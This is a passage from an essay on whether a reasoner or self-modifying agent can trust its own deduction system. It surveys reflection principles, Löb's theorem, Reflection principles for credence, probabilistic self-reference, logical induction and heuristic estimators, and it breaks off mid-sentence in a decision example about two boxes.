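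The reader's original conditional, "if my decisions are reliable, so are my successor's", is harmless if the agent uses it only to compare the two. It can justify replacing a slow sorting routine with a fast one. But the pseudo-random evaluator satisfies a similar conditional, since if its verdicts are true, so are those of an exact copy. To decide whether its deduction engine is worth the energy, an agent has to find out how good the engine is, and the conditional would hold even if the engine were useless.

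## Whether accepting a system of reasoning commits one to its soundness

A mathematician who accepts Peano Arithmetic believes each theorem once she has proved it. Philosophers of mathematics ask whether she should also accept the general claim that whatever Peano Arithmetic proves is true. If she should, then by analogy an agent that uses its deduction engine with no opinion about the engine's soundness lacks a belief it ought to have.

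According to the implicit commitment thesis, anyone who accepts a mathematical system is committed to further statements that the system can't prove, such as its own consistency. The idea owes most to the logician Solomon Feferman. Alan Turing had shown in 1939 how to strengthen a logic repeatedly by adding statements of this kind, now called reflection principles. Feferman studied such sequences in 1962 and wrote that a reflection principle expresses a certain trust in the existing axioms. In *Reflecting on Incompleteness* (1991), he held that accepting the original system implicitly makes the extended ones acceptable.

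*Reflecting on Believability* (Głowacki and Łełyk, 2024) distinguishes a stronger and a weaker reading of "committed". On the stronger reading, the mathematician is obliged to accept the further statements. On the weaker one, she is entitled but not obliged to accept them.

### Three ways of stating soundness

Local reflection is the soundness schema, □φ → φ for each sentence φ. One instance is "if Peano Arithmetic proves that no odd number is the sum of its smaller divisors, then no odd number is". Nobody knows whether such a number exists, but the instance seems safe to accept either way. Another instance is the system's consistency.

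Local reflection adds less to Peano Arithmetic than one might expect, because everything it adds would also follow from a list of statements, each saying that a particular sentence has no proof in Peano Arithmetic. If Peano Arithmetic already proves φ, the instance of local reflection for φ is redundant. If it doesn't, the instance follows from the fact that φ has no proof.

Uniform reflection concerns statements with a gap for a number. For each such statement φ(x), it says

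for every n, if the system proves φ(n), then φ(n)

Uniform reflection lets the mathematician go from "every instance is provable" to the general claim. Goodstein sequences are an example. Each starts with a whole number written in powers of 2, with any exponents also written in powers of 2. The first step changes every 2 to a 3 and subtracts 1, the next changes every 3 to a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it continues with 26, 41 and 60, and the number of steps it takes to reach 0 has more than a hundred million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. Peano Arithmetic can prove this for each starting number, and can prove that every one of these cases is provable, but it can't prove Goodstein's general theorem. Adding uniform reflection makes the theorem provable, while local reflection is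 too weak.

The effect on weaker systems is larger. Elementary Arithmetic has addition, multiplication and powers, but allows induction only for simple properties that one can check by a bounded search. Uniform reflection turns it into full Peano Arithmetic:

1. For each n, Elementary Arithmetic proves "if 0 has property φ, and each number passes φ on to the next, then n has φ". (By going from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and so on up to n.)
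2. Elementary Arithmetic can verify that line 1 holds for every n.
3. So for every n, if 0 has φ and each number passes it on, then n has φ. (By uniform reflection.)

Line 3 is induction for φ, and φ can be any property that the language of arithmetic can express.

Global reflection is the single sentence "everything the system proves is true". It lets the mathematician say that whatever a proof-printing machine prints tomorrow will be true, without listing the sentences. She can't say this in the language of arithmetic, so she has to add the word "true" and some axioms for it. How much global reflection proves depends on these axioms, and the logician Volker Halbach gives a rule of thumb in his talk *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (2026). If the axioms only let her infer φ from "'φ' is true" and vice versa, global reflection proves no more about numbers than local or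 uniform reflection does. It proves more if they also specify how the truth of a compound sentence depends on its parts, for example that "φ and ψ" is true if and only if φ is true and ψ is true.

### Arguments from acceptance to soundness

The usual argument for the thesis relies on the notion of truth. The mathematician accepts the axioms, so she takes them to be true. The rules of inference preserve truth, so by induction on the length of a proof, every theorem is true.

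This argument uses an induction principle for truth, which Peano Arithmetic lacks. Brauer (2022), in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, therefore worries that it shows only what follows from Peano Arithmetic together with a theory of truth, and he offers an argument that doesn't need such a theory. By "mathematical certainty" he means having no mathematical grounds for doubt. Suppose the mathematician is certain of the axioms in this sense but has grounds for doubting "if φ is provable, then φ". There would then be a plausible situation in which φ has a proof but does not hold. One of the axioms must also fail in that situation, so she would have grounds for doubting the axioms after all.

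Brauer requires her to have a description of the axioms that she recognises as describing what she accepts. Otherwise she might accept every axiom without realising that "provable from these axioms" means provable from what she accepts. She needs a belief about what she believes before she can conclude anything about whether those beliefs are reliable. Even then, she gets only the weaker kind of commitment. The argument shows that she has grounds for believing the system is sound, but she may never form that belief.

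Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, derive uniform reflection from two principles about commitment. By the first, if a very weak theory can verify that there is a quick way to convert every proof in one system into a proof in another, then anyone who accepts the second has all the commitments of someone who accepts the first. By the second, if the weak theory can verify that every numerical instance of a statement is an axiom, then accepting the system commits one to the general statement. Their argument for a system S and a statement φ(x) runs as follows:

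1. For any particular p and n, S proves "if p is a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)". If p is such a proof, S can prove φ(n) by following it, and if p isn't, S can check that it isn't.
2. So one can add all these sentences to S as extra axioms without getting any new theorems.
3. Accepting the enlarged list of axioms commits one to "for every p and n, if p is a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)". (By the second principle.)
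4. Accepting S carries the same commitment. (By the first principle, since the extra axioms can be proved in S.)

The sentence in line 3 is uniform reflection for φ. Deriving it takes both principles. The first would hold even if commitments were just theorems, and for ordinary systems one can satisfy the second without adding any new theorems about numbers.

A mathematician who wants to stop at S therefore has to reject one of them, and she has some reason to reject the first. Brauer observes, in a different context, that a person may be in a position to accept one list of axioms for a theory and not another. Here, her only reason for accepting each added axiom is that S proves it. She never had a single reason that covered them all, and the second principle seems to presuppose one when it moves from the instances to the general claim.

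### Reasons that stop at the system

In *Arithmetical Reflection and the Provability of Soundness* (2015), the philosopher Walter Dean objects to the thesis. He calls a system epistemically stable if there is a coherent rationale for accepting it that doesn't oblige anyone to accept statements the system can't prove. He argues that at least two well-known positions have such a rationale.

One is finitism, as William Tait describes it. A finitist accepts only reasoning about finite sequences of objects and what one can build from them step by step. Tait argues that this reasoning coincides with a system called Primitive Recursive Arithmetic. If the finitist also had to accept uniform reflection, even for Elementary Arithmetic, she would get full induction by the three lines above. She could then define functions that grow faster than any in her system, and the step-by-step constructions on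 which she accepted the system can't produce those functions.

Daniel Isaacson takes the other position, that Peano Arithmetic contains exactly the truths one can perceive directly from the concept of a whole number. Seeing that Goodstein's theorem is true requires ideas about infinity, and seeing that Peano Arithmetic is consistent requires ideas about proofs. Colclough (2024), in *Components of Arithmetic Theory Acceptance*, stresses that someone with this view may still believe that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, but needs another reason for it.

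Brauer replies that finitism isn't a counterexample to his version of the thesis. A finitist would need a general notion of function to recognise Primitive Recursive Arithmetic as a description of what she accepts, and finitism doesn't give her one, so she can accept each part of the system but can't grasp the system as a whole. This reply protects Brauer's thesis but concedes Dean's point that the finitist accepts every axiom without being committed to anything further. Brauer also concedes that Isaacson's position refutes the fully general thesis, though he thinks a slightly weaker one holds for reasoners like us.

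In *The Implicit Commitment of Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*, Nicolai and Piazza (2019) look for a commitment that even the people in Dean's examples could accept. They propose that anyone who accepts S takes on a "semantic core", made up of the axioms for the truth of compound sentences and the statement that all the axioms of S are true. Further commitments depend on their reasons for accepting S. Someone with Feferman's outlook may go on to accept the reflection principles, while someone with Isaacson's can stop at the core.

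The core proves no new statements about numbers, so it can't prove that S is consistent. It can prove that the axioms are true and that the main rule of inference preserves truth, but concluding that all theorems are true requires induction for statements containing the word "true", which the core doesn't include. Colclough points out that reconciling the two views this way requires weakening both. The thesis now allows commitments outside the language of S, and stability excludes only new statements in that language.

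This reconciliation wouldn't help the parent agent that has to approve a successor. The parent needs to know that the successor's conclusions are true, but the core covers only the axioms and each single step.

### Coming to believe in soundness

Other philosophers ask how someone could reasonably come to believe that her system is sound if accepting it didn't already commit her to this. In *The Epistemic Lightness of Truth* (2017), Cezary Cieśliński calls a sentence believable, roughly, if there is a reason to accept it that would normally be good enough. Everything S proves is believable, including each sentence "if p is a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)". By another of his rules, a general claim is believable if all its instances are, so uniform reflection is believable too. As with Weaver's notion of assertibility, no rule allows the step from "φ is believable" to φ. The mathematician has to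 take that step herself, and may do so if she knows of nothing against φ.

Horsten (2021), in *On Reflection*, considers only consistency. He rejects the claim that someone who accepts Peano Arithmetic ought to accept its consistency, but argues that she can come to know it without justifying it. He describes a mathematician who begins in a "state of innocence". She believes the axioms without reservation and relies on their consistency, but has never asked herself whether they are consistent. She then notices that she is disposed to believe whatever Peano Arithmetic proves, and realises that her commitment to the system would collapse if she ever derived a contradiction. Horsten thinks she now has two rational options, to revise her commitment or to believe that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

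Horsten draws on Crispin Wright's account of what people may take for granted. Someone who checks the time on her watch presupposes that the watch works. According to Wright, she may rely on a presupposition without justifying it if she has no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure. Wright allows her to trust such a presupposition but not, on these grounds, to believe it. Horsten intends his reflective steps to take her from trust to belief.

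Halbach doubts that accepting a system of reasoning commits one to its soundness. He says he wouldn't accept Horsten's argument in a logic exam in place of a soundness proof, and he notes that logicians have made bad mistakes even in stating their rules. He suspects that implicit commitment is "a delusion". On his account, people who accept a system quickly also accept a theory of truth for it, put together an informal soundness proof, and then forget that they used anything beyond the system.

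This fits the formal results well, because the usual argument from truth does need an extra induction principle. It doesn't quite refute Horsten, who never claims to prove consistency. Zicchetti (2023), in the talk *Soundness Arguments and Transmission*, argues that whether a soundness argument can give someone a justified belief in consistency depends on one's general view of justification. Conservatives hold that one needs independent grounds for a system's consistency before its axioms can justify anything. If they are right, a soundness argument can't provide those grounds. Liberals don't require such grounds in advance, so on their view the argument can justify a belief in consistency.

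### Denying soundness and having no view of it

Halbach remarked that many logicians find it odd, if not incoherent, to accept a theory without believing that it is consistent. A person can lack this belief because she thinks the theory is inconsistent or because she has no view. The arguments that accepting a theory commits one to its consistency apply very differently to these two cases.

A theory can deny its own soundness without contradiction, as the self-hating theory does. Adding Nicolai and Piazza's semantic core leaves that theory consistent, because the core proves nothing new about numbers. A person who accepted both the theory and the core would believe that some proof begins from true axioms, preserves truth at every step and ends in a falsehood. She avoids contradiction only because she can't infer that the proof has a first false line. But a proof is a finite list, so if it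 has a false line, it has a first one. Once she grants this, she must give up an axiom, a rule or her denial of soundness. Brauer's argument leads to the same result, since reasons to think a conclusion is false are also reasons to doubt what it was derived from.

Denying soundness is incoherent for someone who fully believes the axioms and understands what a proof is, but not for someone who only uses the system. An engineer can design a bridge with Newton's mechanics while knowing that it gives false results near the speed of light. Castaldo and Głowacki (2024), in *Implicit Commitments of Instrumental Acceptance*, treat such use as a separate kind of acceptance, which may bring different commitments.

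A reasoner can coherently use a system without having a view on whether it is sound. If this were incoherent, the mathematician would have to believe in the soundness of whatever system she used. Adding the soundness of Peano Arithmetic to her axioms would not be enough, because she would then be using a larger system with no belief in its soundness. By Löb's theorem, she could meet the requirement only by becoming inconsistent, and a standard of coherence can't require inconsistency.

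A defender of the thesis might answer that a person can have commitments without ever fulfilling them all. We are already committed to infinitely many consequences of our beliefs that we will never work out. But failing to work out a consequence doesn't make someone incoherent, so on this reading the mathematician's beliefs are at worst incomplete.

Halbach also gives a reason for caution about filling the gap. He starts from Peano Arithmetic with axioms for truth that apply even to sentences about truth. He finds this theory reasonable, and it proves nothing new about numbers. We can then add the statement that everything this theory proves is true, do the same for the resulting theory, and continue. After any finite number of rounds, the theory still proves only true statements about numbers. But all the rounds together prove of each number that it lacks a certain property and also that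 some number has it, and one more round produces a contradiction. A person who felt obliged to assert the soundness of whatever she had accepted would therefore end up accepting everything. Halbach is cautious about this example because one could reply that the first theory was unreasonable all along.

*Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026) describes a weaker requirement for trusting a theory of truth, that the theory be consistent with its own soundness even if it cannot prove that soundness. If Peano Arithmetic is sound, it meets this requirement, but the self-hating theory does not.

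Once Horsten's mathematician has asked herself whether her axioms are consistent, she owes some explanation if she remains completely confident of every axiom but still declines to say whether they could lead to a contradiction. However, she could go on using Peano Arithmetic while being slightly less than certain of it, and put the chance of a contradiction at one in a million. Horsten's description leaves out this option because it makes her belief unreserved from the start.

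## Trust by degrees

The agent with the deduction engine might trust itself without being certain that it is right, just as a mathematician might trust Peano Arithmetic while being slightly less than certain of it. *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* defines this kind of trust.

### Believed calibration

The post's definition uses two statements about a claim A, a time T and a degree of belief p:

S1: At time T, I believe A to degree p.
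S2: At time T, I believe A to degree p, and A is true.

The agent believes itself calibrated about A at time T if, for every p,

P(S2) = p × P(S1)

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that tomorrow it will be 70 per cent confident that a certain box holds a nickel. To believe itself calibrated, it must give probability 0.14 (0.2 × 0.7) to the possibility that it will have that confidence and the box holds a nickel. If T is the present, the definition amounts to the Self-Respect principle.

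Löb's theorem applies again when p is 1. The equation then becomes P(S2) = P(S1), so the agent gives no probability to being certain of A while A is false. It is therefore certain of "if I am certain of A at time T, then A is true". If □ means "I am certain at time T that", this is □A → A, the first line of Löb's proof. The post's author thought that if T is late enough for the agent to have followed the rest of the proof, it will become certain of A, whatever A is.

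The author then proposed loosening the condition so that P(S2) need only lie between (p − 0.01) and (p + 0.01) times P(S1). The agent now has to be only 99 per cent confident that if it is certain of A, then A is true. Löb's proof no longer works, because the agent need only be 99 per cent confident of its first line. The agent can still reach line 9, the self-referential sentence ψ, with 99 per cent confidence, but line 10 requires it to be certain of ψ.

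One reader objected that with this much slack he would always enter the lottery, because he would expect a 0.5 per cent chance of winning. The author replied that the definition only limits the chance to a range and doesn't place it at the midpoint. The agent can still bet on its own estimate of one in ten million. But its belief in its calibration gives it almost no assurance about that estimate, which could be 100,000 times too low.

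Another reader pointed out that errors can be correlated. Suppose an agent treats each of ten irrelevant observations as doubling the odds of a claim. The first observation only raises its probability from one half to two thirds, but after the tenth the agent thinks the odds are 1,024 to 1. The author answered that an agent can also have beliefs about combinations, such as "I believe A and B, but neither is true". These would let it express doubts about correlated errors, though the definition doesn't require it to have such doubts.

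### Trusting one's later self

If T is in the future, believed calibration is close to a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in *Belief and the Will* (1984). He called it Reflection:

P(A | my future credence in A is r) = r

Suppose the navigator's credence, or degree of belief, that the bar is deep enough is 0.6, and a pilot will report on it in the morning. She thinks the report is equally likely to raise her credence to 0.9 or lower it to 0.3, which average to her current 0.6. If she learned tonight that her credence would be 0.9 in the morning, she could infer that the report would be good and raise her credence to 0.9 straight away.

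This works because she expects her opinion to change only in response to evidence. In *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991), David Christensen imagines a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone who has just taken it expects to be almost certain of this in an hour. By Reflection, she should now be almost certain that she can fly, on the supposition that she will be almost certain later. But her later confidence would come from the drug, so it is no evidence that she can fly. The principle fails when she has reason to distrust her later self. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, describes Reflection as treating one's future selves as experts, and this person knows that her future self will be unreliable about whether she can fly.

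Van Fraassen (1995) replied that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disorder his mind. Ulysses told his crew to tie him to the mast, and did not adopt in advance the opinions he expected to have.

One argument for Reflection is that a bookmaker can exploit anyone who violates it. Suppose the navigator is 60 per cent confident tonight that the bar is deep enough, but knows that a seasickness remedy will make her 99 per cent confident by morning, whatever the depth. Tonight she sells the bookmaker, for 60 coins, a ticket that pays 100 coins if the bar is deep enough. In the morning she buys it back for 99. Each price looks fair to her at the time, but she loses 39 coins whatever the depth. Philosophers call such a series of bets a diachronic Dutch book.

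Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, calls this argument fallacious and denies that rationality requires Reflection. The example supports him, since a navigator who foresees the whole series of bets can refuse the first one without changing her opinion about the bar or the remedy. But Maher also argues that, under suitable conditions, it is irrational to carry out a change of belief that violates Reflection. If the navigator can choose whether to take the remedy, she has good reason not to. Similarly, an agent that can rewrite itself doesn't have to trust every later version of itself, but it can choose not to become one it has reason to distrust.

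Even an agent that satisfies Reflection may have little use for its later opinions. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) proves that a variant of Reflection is equivalent to calibration for questions with two possible answers, and adds that calibration doesn't make people trust the predictions they receive. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

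Spohn (2023) states Reflection only for propositions about the world, and considers the epistemology of the formal sciences a very different topic. This restriction excludes the agent with the deduction engine, because all its questions are mathematical and it changes its mind by thinking longer. It also excludes propositions about the agent's own beliefs, which raise a separate difficulty.

### A sentence about one's own probability

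Let H be the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below one half". An agent that can do arithmetic with the codes of sentences can form H in the same way as the sentence in Löb's proof. Suppose the agent always knows its own probabilities exactly and draws the obvious conclusions from them.

- If its probability for H is 0.3, it knows that this is below one half, so it is certain that H is true. Its probability for H should then be 1.
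- If its probability for H is 0.7, it knows that this is not below one half, so it is certain that H is false. Its probability for H should then be 0.
- If its probability for H is exactly one half, that isn't below one half either, so again its probability for H should be 0.

No probability works, so the agent can't have exact knowledge of its own probabilities.

Believed calibration has the same problem. Suppose the agent rounds its probabilities to two decimal places, so at time T it must believe H to one of 101 degrees. If p is 0.50 or more, H is false whenever the agent believes it to degree p. S2 is then impossible, so P(S2) is 0, and the equation P(S2) = p × P(S1) makes P(S1) equal to 0. If p is below 0.50, H is true whenever the agent believes it to degree p, so P(S2) equals P(S1), and the equation again holds only if P(S1) is 0. The agent would have to rule out all 101 degrees, though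 it knows it will believe H to one of them.

This argument doesn't depend on the agent being certain of anything. The post suggested that refusing to believe anything with probability 1 might be enough to avoid the difficulty with Löb's theorem, but that wouldn't help with H. The slack of 0.01 wouldn't help either. If the agent believes H to degree 0.7, the chance that H is true is 0, which is not between 0.69 and 0.71. The slack allows for error in how often the agent is right, but not for error when the agent picks out its own degree of belief.

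Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász put the slack in the agent's knowledge of its degree of belief instead. Their paper *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) came out of a workshop at MIRI. They require that for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1

In the second half, the inner P is the agent's own symbol for its probabilities. So if the agent's probability for φ lies strictly between two fractions, the agent is certain that it does.

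An agent can satisfy this principle by giving H probability one half. It is then certain that its probability for H is between 0.49 and 0.51, and even that it is between 0.4999 and 0.5001. But it is uncertain whether that probability is slightly below one half, which is the claim H makes. It gives this claim probability one half, so the two probabilities agree.

The intervals have to be open, meaning that they exclude their endpoints. If the agent could also be certain that its probability for H was at least one half, it would conclude that H is false. For each interval around one half, however small, the agent can be certain that its probability lies inside. But it must not combine these certainties into the general claim that its probability lies inside all of them, because only one half itself does. As in Weaver's case of the machine that prints proofs, the agent accepts every instance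 without accepting the general claim.

The paper proves that some consistent assignment of probabilities satisfies the principle for every sentence. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents this as a loophole in Alfred Tarski's theorem that a language like that of arithmetic can't define its own truth. But the proof gives no way to calculate the probabilities. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* thought the principle had little force because the paper had not shown that the language could define the assignment. If it can't, the agent has a symbol that obeys certain rules but no description of the process that produces its beliefs. Yudkowsky warned in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that the result did not yet remove the Löbian obstacle. That would take a version that a computer could follow and a step-by-step account of a self-modifying agent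 using it.

### Löb's proof with a margin

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise for agents that reason with probabilities. Löb's proof breaks down because the agent can be certain of the probabilities it assigns only to within a margin. The paper notes that Armstrong didn't go on to prove that such an agent would approve a successor.

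Suppose the agent can prove "if my probability for φ is at least 0.8, then φ is true". Let ψ be a sentence equivalent to "if my probability for ψ is at least 0.9, then φ". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose my probability for ψ is at least 0.91.
2. Then I am certain that it is above 0.9. (By the interval principle.)
3. I am also at least 91 per cent confident that if it is at least 0.9, then φ. (This is what ψ amounts to.)
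4. So my probability for φ is at least 0.91. (From lines 2 and 3.)
5. So φ is true. (By my trust in myself about φ.)

The agent has shown that φ holds if its probability for ψ is at least 0.91. To prove ψ, it would have to show that φ holds if the probability is at least 0.90. It can replace 0.91 with 0.901 or 0.9001, but line 2 always needs some margin, so the agent never reaches 0.90. Löb's original proof had no such margin, so the agent could go on to conclude ψ and then φ.

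The probabilistic version of the theorem is false when φ is the contradiction ⊥. If the agent knows that its probabilities for a sentence and its denial add up to 1, and that it gives the denial of ⊥ a probability of at least 0.99, it can prove that its probability for ⊥ is at most 0.01. It can then prove "if my probability for ⊥ is at least 0.8, then ⊥ is true", because it can prove that the first half is false. But the agent doesn't have to believe ⊥. It has proved that it is never 80 per cent confident of a contradiction, while an agent that relies only on proofs can't prove that it never proves a contradiction (¬□⊥).

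Probability removes Löb's argument against trust in a particular φ, but the general principle "whatever I am at least 80 per cent sure of is true" is still inconsistent. From it, the agent could prove the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 0.8". It would then have to give that sentence a probability close to 1, which would make the sentence false. This is the paradox of the knower with 80 per cent confidence in place of knowledge. The principle would also be odd for a calibrated agent, which expects about one in five of the things it believes to degree 0.8 to be false.

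The failure of Löb's theorem also has a drawback. The forum post *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* notes that some results about agents that decide by proof depend on the theorem and don't carry over directly to agents that use probabilities. One concerns programs that cooperate by proving things about each other.

### An algorithm that learns to trust itself

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner whose probabilities a computer can calculate. Every day it assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, while a slow theorem prover works in the background. We can think of its probability for a sentence φ on day n, written P<sub>n</sub>(φ), as the price at which it buys or sells a share that pays one dollar if φ is true.

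A trader is a program that runs reasonably fast and decides each day what to buy and sell. The reasoner might keep giving probability one half to a kind of sentence that the theorem prover always later proves. A trader can then buy shares in those sentences for 50 cents each, wait for the proofs and collect a dollar per share. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. The paper proves that such a reasoner exists by constructing one.

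Its introspection theorem concerns a list of sentences φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, φ<sub>3</sub> and so on that a program can generate quickly, one for each day. For any similar lists of bounds a<sub>n</sub> and b<sub>n</sub> and margins δ<sub>n</sub> that shrink towards zero, there are errors ε<sub>n</sub> that also shrink towards zero, such that on every day n,

if a<sub>n</sub> + δ<sub>n</sub> < P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) < b<sub>n</sub> − δ<sub>n</sub>, then P<sub>n</sub>("a<sub>n</sub> < P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) < b<sub>n</sub>") > 1 − ε<sub>n</sub>

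If the inductor's probability is inside the bounds by at least a small margin, the inductor is almost certain that it is inside them. If the probability is clearly outside the bounds, the inductor is almost certain that it is not inside them. This resembles the 2013 principle, with near certainty in place of certainty.

The inductor gives probabilities that approach one half to a daily version of H, "today my probability for this sentence is below one half". If the price were clearly below 50 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would buy. If it were clearly above 50 cents, the sentence would be false and they would sell. The rules require a trader's orders to change gradually with the price, so no trader can switch from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents. The price settles so close to 50 cents that no trader can tell on which side it will fall.

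What does an inductor believe about its later beliefs? Let f(n) be some day after day n, and write E<sub>n</sub> for what the inductor expects on day n. As n grows, the difference between the two sides of the following line shrinks to zero:

P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) ≈ E<sub>n</sub>("P<sub>f(n)</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>)")

The inductor's probability today is roughly what it expects its probability to be later, on average. This alone is a very weak kind of trust. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner who gives φ probability one half. She expects to find out later whether φ is true and to react insanely, giving it probability 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. She expects her later probability to be one half on average, which matches her probability now, even though she thinks she will be wrong about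 φ either way.

The self-trust theorem rules this out. It says roughly that

P<sub>now</sub>(φ | P<sub>later</sub>(φ) > p) ≳ p

where ≳ means "is at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero". If the inductor learned that it would later be more than 95 per cent confident of φ, it would become at least about 95 per cent confident now, even if it currently thinks φ unlikely.

The exact theorem avoids a sharp threshold. Let Ind be a number that is 0 if the later probability is p or less, rises steadily as the probability goes from p to p + δ, and is 1 above that. Let 1(φ) be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Then

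E<sub>n</sub>(1(φ<sub>n</sub>) × Ind) ≳ p × E<sub>n</sub>(Ind)

This has the same form as believed calibration. The left side corresponds to S2 ("I will be more than p confident, and φ is true"), and the right side corresponds to p times S1.

The threshold is gradual because of sentences like H. Suppose φ is "my later probability for φ will be below one half". Given that the later probability will be at least one half, φ is false, and the inductor correctly gives it a probability near 0. A theorem with a sharp threshold would require a probability of about one half. But if the inductor learns only that its later probability will be extremely close to one half, it can't tell which side it will be on, so it gives φ a probability of roughly one half. *Logical Induction* points out that the inductor can therefore trust its later self in general and still expect to do better on paradoxical sentences.

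The theorem doesn't conflict with the drug example, because the later probabilities are the ones that the same algorithm will calculate if it keeps running and nobody drugs it or edits its code. If an inductor expected someone to replace it with a different program before day f(n), the theorem would give it no assurance about the new program's beliefs.

Logical inductors also develop some trust in the theorem prover. An inductor based on Peano Arithmetic becomes almost certain that no contradiction will turn up within a thousand symbols, a million, or any other limit that a program can calculate. It would therefore learn to refuse the bookmaker's contract if the contract had a deadline. But if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, the inductor's probability that no contradiction will ever turn up approaches a number strictly between 0 and 1. Without a deadline, the inductor would pay ten coins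 for a possible hundred if it assigns a contradiction a probability above 10 per cent, and the theorem doesn't settle whether it does.

### What "in the limit" leaves open

These theorems guarantee that errors eventually become small, but they guarantee nothing about any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we ruin its beliefs on the 23rd day, for example by setting all its probabilities to 0. The same is true if we ruin its beliefs on each of the first billion days.

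Suppose that on its thousandth day an inductor has to decide whether to trust its judgement about tomorrow's two boxes. It knows from the self-trust theorem that its errors about any suitable list of sentences shrink towards zero, but not how far they have already shrunk. *Logical Induction* notes that for a single sentence on a single day it is "hard to say" whether the inductor will be right even about its own probabilities, since it may not have learned yet how the sentence relates to them. To rely on the theorem here, the inductor would need to believe that it had been running long enough, which is a further belief about its own reliability.

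An example in the paper shows why it is difficult for the agent to check its record instead. A long list of sentences is divided into clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each cluster has its own digit of π, extremely late in the expansion, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false otherwise. A reasoner who can't predict these digits should give each sentence probability one half. If the cluster of a billion sentences turns out to be true, at least nine tenths of the sentences so far have been true. If the next cluster is false, at least nine tenths have been false. Both times the record makes one half look like a bad estimate, though it was reasonable for every sentence. The errors within a cluster are correlated, which was also the second reader's worry about believed calibration.

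The calibration theorems avoid such cases. In the long run, about 80 per cent of the sentences to which the inductor gives a probability near 80 per cent are true, provided that this frequency converges. The inductor's predictions are also right on average in the long run if it can learn the outcome of each one before making the next. Neither theorem applies to a decision the agent faces only once. The paper also notes that a reasoner can cheat at calibration, for example by giving probability 80 per cent to things it is sure of to improve its record at that level.

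The paper describes its algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. The algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't decide what to think about. So it wouldn't solve the problem of the agent that wants to save energy, even if trusting itself gave it a reason to keep its reasoning.

### Estimates that change with new arguments

A reasoner may also have to make an estimate from only a few arguments. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose a program called a heuristic estimator, which takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, it always gives an answer, even with no arguments.

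Their main example is the number of twin primes, pairs of primes like 11 and 13 that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we know nothing about how x being prime affects whether x + 2 is prime, we can treat the two as independent and multiply their probabilities, which gives about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. The same reasoning gives probability 1 that there are infinitely many twin primes.

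But it also gives probability 1 that infinitely many primes differ by 1. That is false, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The paper concludes that these probabilities measure uncertainty due to chance, but not the possibility that someone will notice a connection the argument overlooked. An estimator's certainty about a conclusion may therefore be no guide to its reliability.

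An estimator can't count on new arguments to improve its estimate either. Christiano, Neyman and Xu think that even valid arguments can make a good estimator's answer worse. Twin primes seem to provide an example. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles the estimated chance that x + 2 is prime. Correcting for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on then lowers the estimate to about 1.32 times the original. If that figure is right, as mathematicians believe, an estimator that had considered only the argument about odd numbers would be further from the truth than one that had considered none of these arguments.

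Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, argue that such an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. They propose two conditions. The first, iterated estimation, requires, roughly, that the estimator's present answer equal its estimate of the answer it will give after seeing more arguments. The second, error orthogonality, requires its later errors to be unrelated to its later answers, so that, for example, it doesn't expect its high answers to be too high.

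The reasoner who expects to react insanely satisfies the first condition but not the second. Here φ counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. If φ is true, her later answer will be 0, so her error multiplied by her answer will also be 0. If φ is false, her answer will be 1 and her error −1, so the product will be −1. The product she expects is therefore −0.5, while error orthogonality requires 0. She can predict that any high answer she gives will be too high.

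An estimator that answered 0 to every question would be useless, yet it would meet both conditions, because it would correctly predict its later answers and its errors multiplied by those answers would always be 0. The 2022 paper rules this estimator out with other requirements, such as giving the right answer when the quantity is a known constant. The 2024 paper also considers a more direct test, accuracy, which requires an estimator's errors to average zero over a range of mathematical expressions. It finds barriers to building an accurate estimator in both of the estimation problems it examines.

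## When a doubtful judge is still worth obeying

An agent choosing between two closed boxes only needs to know whether its engine is better than its other options, not exactly how reliable the engine is. An agent that looks only at worst cases can't tell, because following the engine and guessing could both lead it to the fatal box. Suppose it compares expected values instead.

### The boxes with probabilities

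As before, opening the right box is worth 5, opening the wrong one costs 1,000, and running the engine costs 1. Let q be the agent's probability that the engine picks the right box. If the agent runs the engine and does what it recommends, it can expect

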